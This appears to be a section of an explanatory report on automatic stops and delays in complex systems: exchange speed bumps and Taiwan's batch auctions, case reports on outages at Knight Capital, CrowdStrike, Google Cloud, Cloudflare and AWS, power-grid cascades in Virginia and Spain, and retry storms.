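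IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and moved shares to the new system in alphabetical order. This gave researchers an unusually good comparison, because a company's initial has little to do with how its shares trade. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) found that trading costs fell on average, and fell most for shares that had traded heavily on IEX. Market makers also lost less to faster or better-informed traders. The effect on how well prices reflected information was mixed. IEX's deliberate delay may explain only part of the improvement. IEX had already operated as a private trading venue, and Hu finds it plausible that its new legal status contributed by reducing the risk from orders that sweep across several exchanges.

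From September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha used a delay that favoured firms offering to trade. It added a random 1 to 3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to orders that would otherwise trade immediately, but exempted certain orders from these firms. Suppose an investor wants 10,000 shares and sends part of the order to each of several exchanges. While Alpha holds its part, fast market makers there see the trades elsewhere and withdraw their offers, so the investor has to buy the remaining shares at a worse price.

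Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that Alpha's delay raised fast market makers' profits there at the expense of other firms offering to trade and of the market as a whole. But in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a Bank of Canada paper, Anderson, Andrews and colleagues found no evidence that the delay changed trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate. Alpha later switched to a fixed delay of one millisecond. According to TSX, brokers can now time their orders to reach every exchange together, so market makers on Alpha get no warning.

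A delay at one exchange can also worsen trading conditions at exchanges without one. In Brolley's model, in *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, well-informed investors leave the delayed exchange for a conventional one. Trading conditions improve at the delayed exchange but worsen at the conventional one, so a study of the delayed exchange alone would find only the improvement. Investors as a whole end up worse off in the model.

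US regulators have been wary of one-sided delays. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rejected a proposal by the exchange Cboe EDGA that would have let market makers change their prices while incoming orders waited. EDGA had argued that this would lead market makers to offer more shares at better prices. FindKnowDo's *SEC Rejects Cboe EDGA Exchange-Proposed Trading Speed Bump* reports that the SEC's investor advocate had called the plan discriminatory on its face.

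It is hard to tell from exchange records whether speed bumps slow the arms race for speed, because firms' spending on speed is difficult to observe and may change for other reasons. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican (2019) ran a laboratory trading experiment in which one-sided delays reduced investment in speed by about 20 percent. But in the model in Aoyagi's *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (2021), a longer delay can increase traders' demand for speed.

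### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan provides the most direct evidence on batch auctions because its stock exchange moved all its shares from them to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Until then, the exchange matched orders about every five seconds. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones before and after the switch.

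| Measure | Change after auctions ended, relative to Korea |
|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders | Up 36.4 percent |
| What market makers kept after those losses | Down 10.9 percent |
| Spread between the best quoted prices | Up 13.3 percent |
| Spread that traders actually paid | Up 5.1 percent |
| Shares available at the best prices | Down 3.4 percent (weak evidence) |

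Market makers' losses rose, as Budish and colleagues' theory predicts, but it is less certain that the total cost of trading rose. The spread that traders pay is the sum of the table's first two measures, which averaged 4.7 and 17.7 basis points before the switch. Indriawan and colleagues estimated that the first rose 36.4 percent (1.7 basis points) and the second fell 10.9 percent (1.9 basis points), which would make trading slightly cheaper. They estimated each change separately, so the figures need not add up exactly. Without the Korean comparison, the averages do add up, and the cost rose from 22.4 to 23.5 basis points. In less heavily traded shares, the two changes cancelled out.

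Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. Using Hong Kong for comparison, it reports that continuous trading in Taiwan narrowed spreads, steadied prices and increased the number of shares on offer. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in the outcome, but Budish also had an interest when he helped measure the races that his proposal would end.

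The choice of comparison matters because Taiwan switched every share on the same day, in the middle of the COVID-19 crash. If the pandemic widened spreads more in Hong Kong than in Korea, continuous trading would look better when Taiwan is compared with Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues matched individual companies and left February to April out of their main analysis, and their results held when they included those months. Their study is therefore the stronger evidence, but it covers one switch in one market. Taiwan's auctions also lasted five seconds, while Budish and colleagues suggest a tenth of a second, so the results may not apply to shorter auctions.

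Trading volume rose in both studies. Exchanges earn money from volume, which may explain why few choose auctions even if auctions would make trading cheaper. By 2021, Cboe was the only US exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions, and it planned to run them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

### Time for machines and time for people

The trading firm that mistook cents for dollars sent 200 orders a second for half a minute before its operator looked at the screen. If the operator can cancel orders that are still waiting, a delay of D seconds reduces the response time by D. With r orders a second and a response time of T, the number of mistaken orders that go through is

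r(T − D),

or none if the delay is at least as long as the response time. The table applies this to the trading firm. The last column shows how far a share typically moves during the delay, assuming a simple random walk with a daily volatility of 2 percent.

| Delay on every order | Mistaken orders that go through | Typical price move during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 350 microseconds, as at IEX | 6,000 | 0.02 basis points |
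| 3 milliseconds, the longest at Alpha | 5,999 | 0.07 basis points |
| A tenth of a second | 5,980 | 0.4 basis points |
| 5 seconds | 5,000 | 3 basis points |
| 30 seconds | 0 | 7 basis points |
| 1 minute | 0 | 10 basis points |

The shortest delay that would let the operator stop every order is about 86,000 times as long as IEX's, and it still leaves no time to work out what has gone wrong. Taiwan's auctions last five seconds, which is long enough for the average driver to take over an automated car but not to understand the surrounding traffic.

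A delay long enough for people to respond would be expensive on a stock exchange. In half a minute, a share's price typically moves by more than twice the average spread in Aquilina and colleagues' London data. The move could help or hurt the trader, but in Greenwald and Stein's model this kind of uncertainty makes buyers cut their orders. Waiting costs much less where values change slowly. For example, a company could hold every payment to a new supplier for an hour and lose almost nothing.

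US rules have also discouraged longer delays. The trade-through rule bars an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, but it protects only prices that traders can reach automatically and immediately. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2005, automated markets often responded in 1 second and manual ones in 15, the SEC later recalled. When it approved IEX in 2016, the SEC treated intentional delays of less than a millisecond as too small to matter, according to Star-Advertiser's *Newest stock exchange looks to slow down high-speed traders*. An exchange that gave people 15 seconds to react would have lost the rule's protection.

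That obstacle may soon disappear. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports that the SEC has proposed abolishing the rule. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, writes that changes to the wider set of regulations could come in early 2027. An exchange with a long delay would still need customers willing to wait.

The operator also needs useful information during the delay. At 200 orders a second, a one-minute delay would leave 12,000 orders waiting, far too many to read. A display comparing the total about to be spent with the usual amount for that time of day would let the operator see the problem at a glance.

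## Case reports: faulty software releases and the stops that came late

Displaying a program's spending helps only if someone acts on it in time. When US markets opened on 1 August 2012, senior staff at the trading firm Knight Capital could see a large unwanted position building on their monitoring screen, but the firm's software kept trading for about 45 minutes. Official reports on Knight, and on later failures at CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, record when each fault began, when people noticed it and when the stop took effect. A regulator wrote the Knight report, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The other three companies wrote their own reports, which are therefore better evidence of the order of events than of how well anyone responded.

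### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Knight's router split each customer's order into many smaller ones, and a counter stopped Power Peg from sending more once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop by itself if switched on.

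In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

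Knight had installed the code in stages, on a few servers a day from 27 July. But the exchange's programme hadn't begun, so the code had no live orders to process, and installing it in stages could hardly have exposed the mistake.

| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | A Knight system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these emails before the market opens. |
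| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without end. Senior staff see the position growing. |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes the problem worse. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders. |

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. This left Knight owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others that it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

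The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half of warning, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The monitoring screen didn't show each account's limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Rolling back to the previous version is usually the safest response to a bad release, but it is safe only if the old version can handle what the rest of the system now sends it. Knight's rollback activated Power Peg on the seven servers that had been working, because customers' orders still carried the reused flag.

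Knight had no circuit breaker on its own spending. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. If the combined position of $6.65 billion grew steadily, it passed $2 million within the first second. An enforced limit of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of roughly $14 million if losses also grew steadily. A limit that high, a hundred times the account's normal one, would rarely cause a false trip.

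Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically after large losses. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send bad orders too.

### Market access rules and kill functions

The SEC charged Knight under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010 for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. The rule requires automatic controls that block an order if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The rule also requires controls that block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. The firm must keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must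 certify each year that they comply.

Knight did check orders before they reached the router, but all 212 customer orders were genuine, so these checks had no errors to catch. The fault arose in the router, and the SEC found that Knight had no adequate control between the router and the market. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the problem at once. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

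The US rule requires automatic limits but doesn't mention a kill switch. The order against Knight comes closer to doing so, because it criticises the firm for having no procedure to halt the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to consider their own controls in that light.

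European Union law is more explicit. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. That alone would have done little for Knight, because its trades were already complete and its router kept producing new orders. The regulation also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again, which fits the case better.

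### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, which the company calls a sensor, monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike changes the sensor's behaviour by releasing new versions and, between versions, by sending out small files of detection rules for the installed sensor to read.

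CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a mismatch introduced into the program in February 2024. A new type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every rule accepted any value for the 21st piece and the program never tried to read it. The automated tests and the first several files that CrowdStrike sent to customers used the same kind of rule, so they did not expose the fault.

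The file of 19 July contained the first rule that needed the 21st value. Looking for that value, the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program, which tested each file before release, was also written for 21 values, so it passed the file. The checker and the file relied on the same mistaken specification, a shared weakness of the kind that the IEC warns can disable two safety systems at once. Loading the file on one machine running the customers' version of the program would have been a better test.

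CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC without a staged rollout. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to Converge Digest's *CrowdStrike cites errors with its QA process*. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated this was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines and other large organisations.

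The withdrawal protected only machines that had not yet received the file. CrowdStrike's software loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious programs that also load early. A crashed machine could therefore crash again on restarting, before it could download a corrected file. Repairing a machine meant starting it in Windows' safe mode, which loads only essential software, and deleting the file. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours. On 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its sensors were online again.

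Releasing the update to 1 percent of machines first would have limited the damage to about 85,000 of them, provided that CrowdStrike then waited long enough to notice that they had stopped reporting. A crashed machine can't report an error, so monitoring has to treat a missing report as a sign of trouble. After the incident, CrowdStrike added test installations for these files and began releasing them to one group after another, with a waiting period between groups. It also let customers choose when and where to accept them.

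### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing to other companies. Each request to it passes through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May 2025. Google released the code region by region, but the new check would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared in the database. No such policy existed during the rollout, so the release went through every region without the faulty code being run.

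At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a quota policy with blank fields, which Google's systems copied around the world almost instantly. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The policy reaches every region. |
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating. |
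| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing an off switch. |
| 25 minutes | The switch is ready to send out. |
| 40 minutes | The switch has reached every region, and smaller regions are recovering. |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The region in the central United States recovers fully. |

Google had built the off switch, which it calls a red button, into the new code as a precaution. Without it, engineers would have had to repair the program or remove the bad data everywhere. Finding the cause took 10 of the 40 minutes. Engineers spent the other 30 preparing the switch and sending it out, so the stop took far longer to cross the network than the fault had.

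The code lacked a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code off until engineers enable it for one group of users at a time. With a flag, Google would have enabled the new check for its internal projects first, and it believes it would have caught the fault there. A flag works like an off switch that starts in the off position, so it can protect users before anyone notices a failure.

Recovery was slow in the largest regions because many copies of Service Control restarted together and all read from the same database. Suppose 1,000 copies restart at once and the database can serve 100 a second. Most of their requests time out, and if the copies all retry immediately, they overload the database again. If each copy waits a random time of up to 20 seconds, about 50 requests arrive each second, which the database can handle. The usual remedy, randomised exponential backoff, also makes each copy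 wait longer after every failed attempt. Service Control didn't have it, so engineers slowed the restarts and sent some of the load to other databases.

The outage also disabled the system Google used to tell customers about outages, and Google's first public report came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. A customer with a backup elsewhere might not have known to switch to it.

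### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. It delivers pages and filters out attacks, partly with a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the features, or request traits, that the model uses. Cloudflare generates a new version of this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

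Cloudflare (2025) traces its November outage to a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made the query behind the model's feature file return duplicate entries. The model's software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The duplicates pushed the file past 200, and the software that carried customers' traffic crashed. Cloudflare had set the limit to stop the program from using too much memory. The program enforced the limit but had no safe response to reaching it, such as rejecting the new file and keeping the old one.

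Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, adding to the suspicion. Although Cloudflare staged the database change, it sent every new file the database produced to the whole network.

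The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automatic test detected them at 11:31. At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by routing two affected services around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger and were working to restore an older one. They stopped production of new files at 14:24 and had a good file in place across the network at 14:30. Because detection took only three minutes of the three-hour response, a more sensitive alarm would have made almost no difference. An automatic return to the last working file could have ended the outage within minutes.

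The remaining services took until 17:06 to recover. As at Google, returning demand caused a second problem, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel that customers use to change their settings. Many customers had been unable to log in during the outage because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had also failed.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had chosen to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. Continuing after an error can do harm too, so the right default depends on how customers use the result.

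### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, a kill switch caused an outage. Cloudflare was responding to a newly disclosed weakness in React, software that many websites use. To inspect requests for attacks, it was gradually rolling out an increase in how much of each request it could hold in memory, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so they turned it off.

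They did so with a kill switch designed to disable a faulty filtering rule quickly. Its commands reach every server within seconds, without a staged rollout. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used the switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but had never used it on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later step in the program looked for the rule's result, found nothing and failed.

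Cloudflare sent the command at 08:47 UTC, and it had its full effect by 08:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later. An error that had been in the code for years made requests fail for about 25 minutes for customers who together account for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats this as a failure caused by a reliability system. Perrow makes the same complaint about safety devices. The switch had helped to end earlier incidents, so the outage doesn't show that Cloudflare would be better off without it. But those earlier successes showed only that the switch worked on the kinds of rule staff had used it on. Testing it on one rule of each kind on a spare server would have revealed the error.

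That morning, engineers released the larger memory limit carefully because it affected customers, but they used the kill switch to remove the testing tool from every server at once because it seemed irrelevant to customers. If they had first tried the kill switch on 1 percent of servers for a few minutes, about 0.3 percent of traffic would have failed.

### The promise to stage configuration

On 19 December Cloudflare published *Code Orange* (2025), a plan to prevent further outages of this kind. The company said it already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with an automatic rollback if measurements worsened. It had not done this for configuration, the settings and data that control how the software behaves. It promised to use the same process for all production systems by the end of March 2026.

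The work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet so that traffic can reach them. Staff had removed blocks by hand when customers asked. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers automated this risky step as part of the plan. The new program was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting removal, but because of a bug it received a list of all blocks and began deleting them.

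The program deleted 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks, about 22 a minute, in the 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. Because it worked through the list one part at a time, three-quarters of the blocks were still in place when it stopped. Deleting the rest at that pace would have taken more than another two hours. Restoring everything took until 23:03, more than four hours after the deletions stopped, because some customers had also lost the settings attached to their addresses.

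Staged release for this system was still unfinished. Tuber and Trumic also describe plans for a circuit breaker that would stop changes when too many happen too fast. A breaker with a threshold of 100 deletions would have fired in under five minutes.

Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) on 1 May that the plan was complete. A new internal system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and reverses it if they are bad. It can handle both a data file like the one in November and a control setting like the one in December. Programs that receive unreadable data should now keep the last good version. If they have none, they either block traffic or let it through without the feature, depending on which the team has judged less harmful.

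Cloudflare had also found that its security controls kept engineers from the tools they needed during both outages. It set up backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April.

The new safeguards cover somewhat less than Cloudflare promised. The company says that configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", and that teams add further kinds of configuration to Snapstone when they identify a risk. A setting that seems harmless, as the testing tool did in December, could therefore still reach the network instantly. Cloudflare was also still extending another measure, which divides services into separate copies for different groups of customers so that a change can reach the least critical group first.

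### How the damage grew

The incidents differ in how quickly the fault spread and in whether the harm ended when the stop took effect.

| Incident | Spread | Time to the stop | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | One of eight servers, then the others | About 45 minutes | Billions of dollars of unwanted positions |
| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million machines over 78 minutes | 78 minutes | Crashed machines that needed individual repair |
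| Google Cloud | Every region within seconds | 40 minutes | Up to two more hours of overload in the largest regions |
| Cloudflare, November | The whole network, on and off at first | About 3 hours | More than two and a half hours of restarts and backlogs |
| Cloudflare, December | 28 percent of traffic within a minute | 25 minutes | No further disruption reported |

Knight's losses built up steadily, but the faults at Google and Cloudflare reached customers within seconds, too fast for anyone to limit how many were affected. A late stop still helps in such cases if the harm lasts only as long as the fault, because each customer then loses less service. If Cloudflare had reversed the December change in 12 minutes instead of 25, customers would have lost about half as much service.

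The harm from CrowdStrike's faulty file continued after the company withdrew it, because the company could not quickly restore crashed machines centrally. A faster withdrawal could only have protected machines that had not yet downloaded the file, so a staged rollout would have helped much more than a better kill switch. The same is true of any system that can lock out its own operators or lose the connection needed to repair it.

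### Why some updates skip the stages

In every case except Knight's, the company tested or staged its program code but let data reach the whole system at once. CrowdStrike stresses in its report that its detection files are configuration data, not code. That distinction is a poor guide to risk, because many of a program's instructions run only when certain data arrive, so new data can trigger code that has never run before. Google tested its program in a region-by-region release, but without the policy that would make it fail, and the policy then reached every region at once.

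Companies also have reasons to send data quickly. Attackers change their methods, so Cloudflare's bot detector is less useful if its file is out of date. Customers expect a new security setting to work everywhere as soon as they save it. Google wants a quota to apply worldwide, since otherwise a customer could exceed it by using a region that hasn't yet received the new number. Staging each kind of data also takes work, and before Snapstone each team at Cloudflare had to arrange it separately.

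These reasons more often justify shortening the stages of a release than skipping them. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful but rarely necessary. It could send its bot file to a few servers one minute before the rest, with little loss of protection against bots. For quotas, a gradual release would probably let some customers briefly exceed their limits. Google has accepted this and now intends to spread such data in steps, even where the business wants instant consistency.

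CrowdStrike had a stronger case for releasing updates quickly in general than for rushing the July file, which CrowdStrike (2024) describes as a routine update to gather information about possible new attack techniques. Suppose one such file in 10,000 would crash all 8.5 million machines. Trying every file on 1 percent of them for an hour first would prevent about 840 crashes per file on average. If a crash is as harmful as a break-in, the delay is worthwhile unless it would let attackers into more than 840 machines. A file that only gathers information is unlikely to prevent that many break-ins in its first hour, but one that blocks an attack already under way might.

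Incident reports leave out the many fast updates that cause no trouble, so they can't show how often a bad file occurs. But a short first stage is still worthwhile at quite low failure rates, because a bad file can do far more damage than a brief delay.

Checking data on arrival is an alternative that takes almost no time. A program that rejects an unreadable file and keeps the old one would have avoided the November outage, and Google's code could have ignored a policy with blank fields. But a check finds only the errors its designer thought of. CrowdStrike's checker passed the faulty file, and a price of 4,000 for a $40 share would pass a check that only tests whether the number is readable. A staged rollout can catch errors that nobody predicted, as long as they show up in the measurements.

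Kill switches have the best claim to skip staged rollout, but only when the system is already in trouble, because a stop that arrives in stages leaves part of the system failing while it spreads. When Google sent out its red button, Service Control was down in every region, so a faulty switch could have done little further damage and each minute of delay kept customers offline. When Cloudflare turned off its testing tool, everything was working, so it gained nothing from reaching every server within seconds and put the whole network at risk. An operator could build the same switch with two speeds, a gradual one for routine use and an instant one for emergencies. Routine use would also test the switch on a few servers at a time before an emergency.

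## Case reports: automatic stops that spread or caused harm

Cloudflare's kill switch caused an outage in December 2025 when an engineer used it, but automatic stops can do damage without anyone triggering them. Each one removes something from a system, such as a customer, a generator or a car, and the rest of the system has to run without it. If many stops measure the same quantity, they may also trigger at the same time.

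### Many small stops at once

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia and short-circuited it. The line's protection cut off the fault within 42 milliseconds. Many short circuits clear by themselves, so an automatic control reconnected the line to test whether this one had. It tried three times from each end, but the fault was permanent. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, and each time the nearby voltage briefly dropped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

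About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The utilities' equipment did not disconnect any of it. Data centres have batteries to cover short dips in voltage, and typically return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also had a control that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours.

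Every device operated as it was set to. The line's protection removed a short circuit, the reclosing control tested whether the fault had gone, and the counters disconnected the computers from a supply that kept dipping. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing attempts and the counters, which the grid's operators had not anticipated.

When a grid suddenly loses customers, its frequency rises because it has too much generation, and its voltage rises because less power is flowing. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports a larger event on 22 July 2026. After a single fault, data centres disconnected 2,970 megawatts, which raised the voltage and led others to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4 percent of PJM's load, and operators took nine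 minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits.

The second wave of disconnections was 37 percent as large as the first. If each wave sets off another r times its own size, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the first wave, or about 1.6 times when r is 0.37. If r is 1 or more, the waves don't shrink, and the cascade continues until nothing is left to disconnect.

Generation losses in Spain grew on 28 April 2025, and the blackout that followed cut off more than 50 million people there and in Portugal. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events.

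| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, smaller ones lose 208, and voltages rise. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several regions. |
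| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens and the grid collapses. |

The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Under Spanish rules at the time, renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing any and the voltage rose for the plants that remained.

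Each plant's protection system measured the local voltage and disconnected the plant to protect its equipment. The trips were correct by that standard, but some broke the grid's rules. The panel found that some plants had set their thresholds below the required limit, and that some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts for short periods and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

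The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when generation is short and the frequency falls, whereas this cascade began with high voltage. Disconnecting customers also tends to raise the voltage further, as happened when the data centres disconnected in Virginia. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. Spain had some unused equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch it on by hand and did not have time.

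Giving devices different thresholds might keep them from tripping together, but it helps only if each trip doesn't push the measured quantity closer to the next threshold. When operators disconnect customers in blocks as the frequency falls, the first block slows the fall and may make it unnecessary to disconnect the rest. In Spain, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others, so staggered thresholds would have spaced out the losses without stopping them.

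Staggering would have worked better in Virginia, because the data centres' departure did not cause the voltage dips. Suppose the load that dropped off at the third dip had been split evenly among data centres set to disconnect after three, four and five dips. About 420 megawatts would have left at the third dip and another 420 five seconds later. The last 420 would have stayed connected, because no minute contained more than four dips. Alternatively, the line could have been set to wait over a minute between rounds of reclosing, though this would have lengthened the interruption when a fault was temporary. NERC recommends considering load loss when setting reclosing controls, but it doesn't report testing either change.

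PJM wants data centres to ride through brief disturbances by staying connected. It faced the same problem with wind and solar plants, and agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards for data centres by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

### Protection that removes healthy capacity

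Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region that began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. A software error had deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. the next day, but AWS's own protective mechanisms caused some of the later problems.

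Load balancers spread customers' traffic across many servers, while a separate system tests each server and removes any that fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a backlog delayed the network settings for new servers, and the testing system brought those servers into use before the settings arrived. Healthy servers therefore failed a test and were removed, then passed the next test and returned. This constant switching overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Customers' connections failed where too little capacity remained.

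Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36, which returned the healthy equipment to service and ended the errors. They switched the failover back on that afternoon.

A failed test connection looks the same whether the server is broken or its network settings haven't arrived. The number of failures is a better clue, because a large share of independent servers rarely breaks at once. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

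Suppose 100 servers run at 60 percent of capacity. If a faulty test removes 50, the other 50 are loaded to 120 percent of capacity and may start failing tests too. A cap of 20 removals would keep the load on the rest at 75 percent. But if 30 servers really are broken, the cap keeps 10 of them in use, and one request in eight fails. An operator can set the cap no higher than the spare capacity, so a service with little slack can remove only a few servers.

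In its account, AWS announces this limit but doesn't report how it performs. The errors ended when engineers disabled the failover, which is good evidence that the removals were doing harm but doesn't show what size of limit would have prevented it.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A timeout is a small automatic stop in which a program gives up on a request that has taken too long. The program often sends the request again, and if thousands of programs do this to a slow server, they add to the load that made it slow. Engineers call this a retry storm. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for the wider class of failures in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes the parts of such a failure as a vulnerable state,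 a trigger that starts the overload, and a sustaining effect that keeps it going.

Charapko (2024) gives an example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. A short spike overloads it, and it stays overloaded after demand falls back to 750. It recovers only once demand drops below about 500.

A simple calculation gives the same figure. If every request times out and each caller tries once more, the server receives twice the real demand, so it can catch up only when demand is below half its capacity. With k retries, the limit is

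capacity / (1 + k).

Three retries would lower the limit to 250 requests a second. An operator could rule out the failure by keeping demand below the limit, but with one retry that leaves half the server's capacity unused. A retry budget leaves less unused. If callers may repeat at most 10 percent of their requests, 750 requests a second become at most 825, and the server recovers by itself. The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* lists retry budgets among the remedies, along with answering the newest requests first during an overload, because callers have probably given up on the oldest.

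AWS had a failure like this in October 2025. The system that manages its physical servers has to keep a lease, a regularly renewed record of control, on each one. The leases expired while the DynamoDB database was unreachable. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The system made no progress for almost two hours. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited new work and restarted selected machines to clear the queues. All the leases were restored 74 minutes later.

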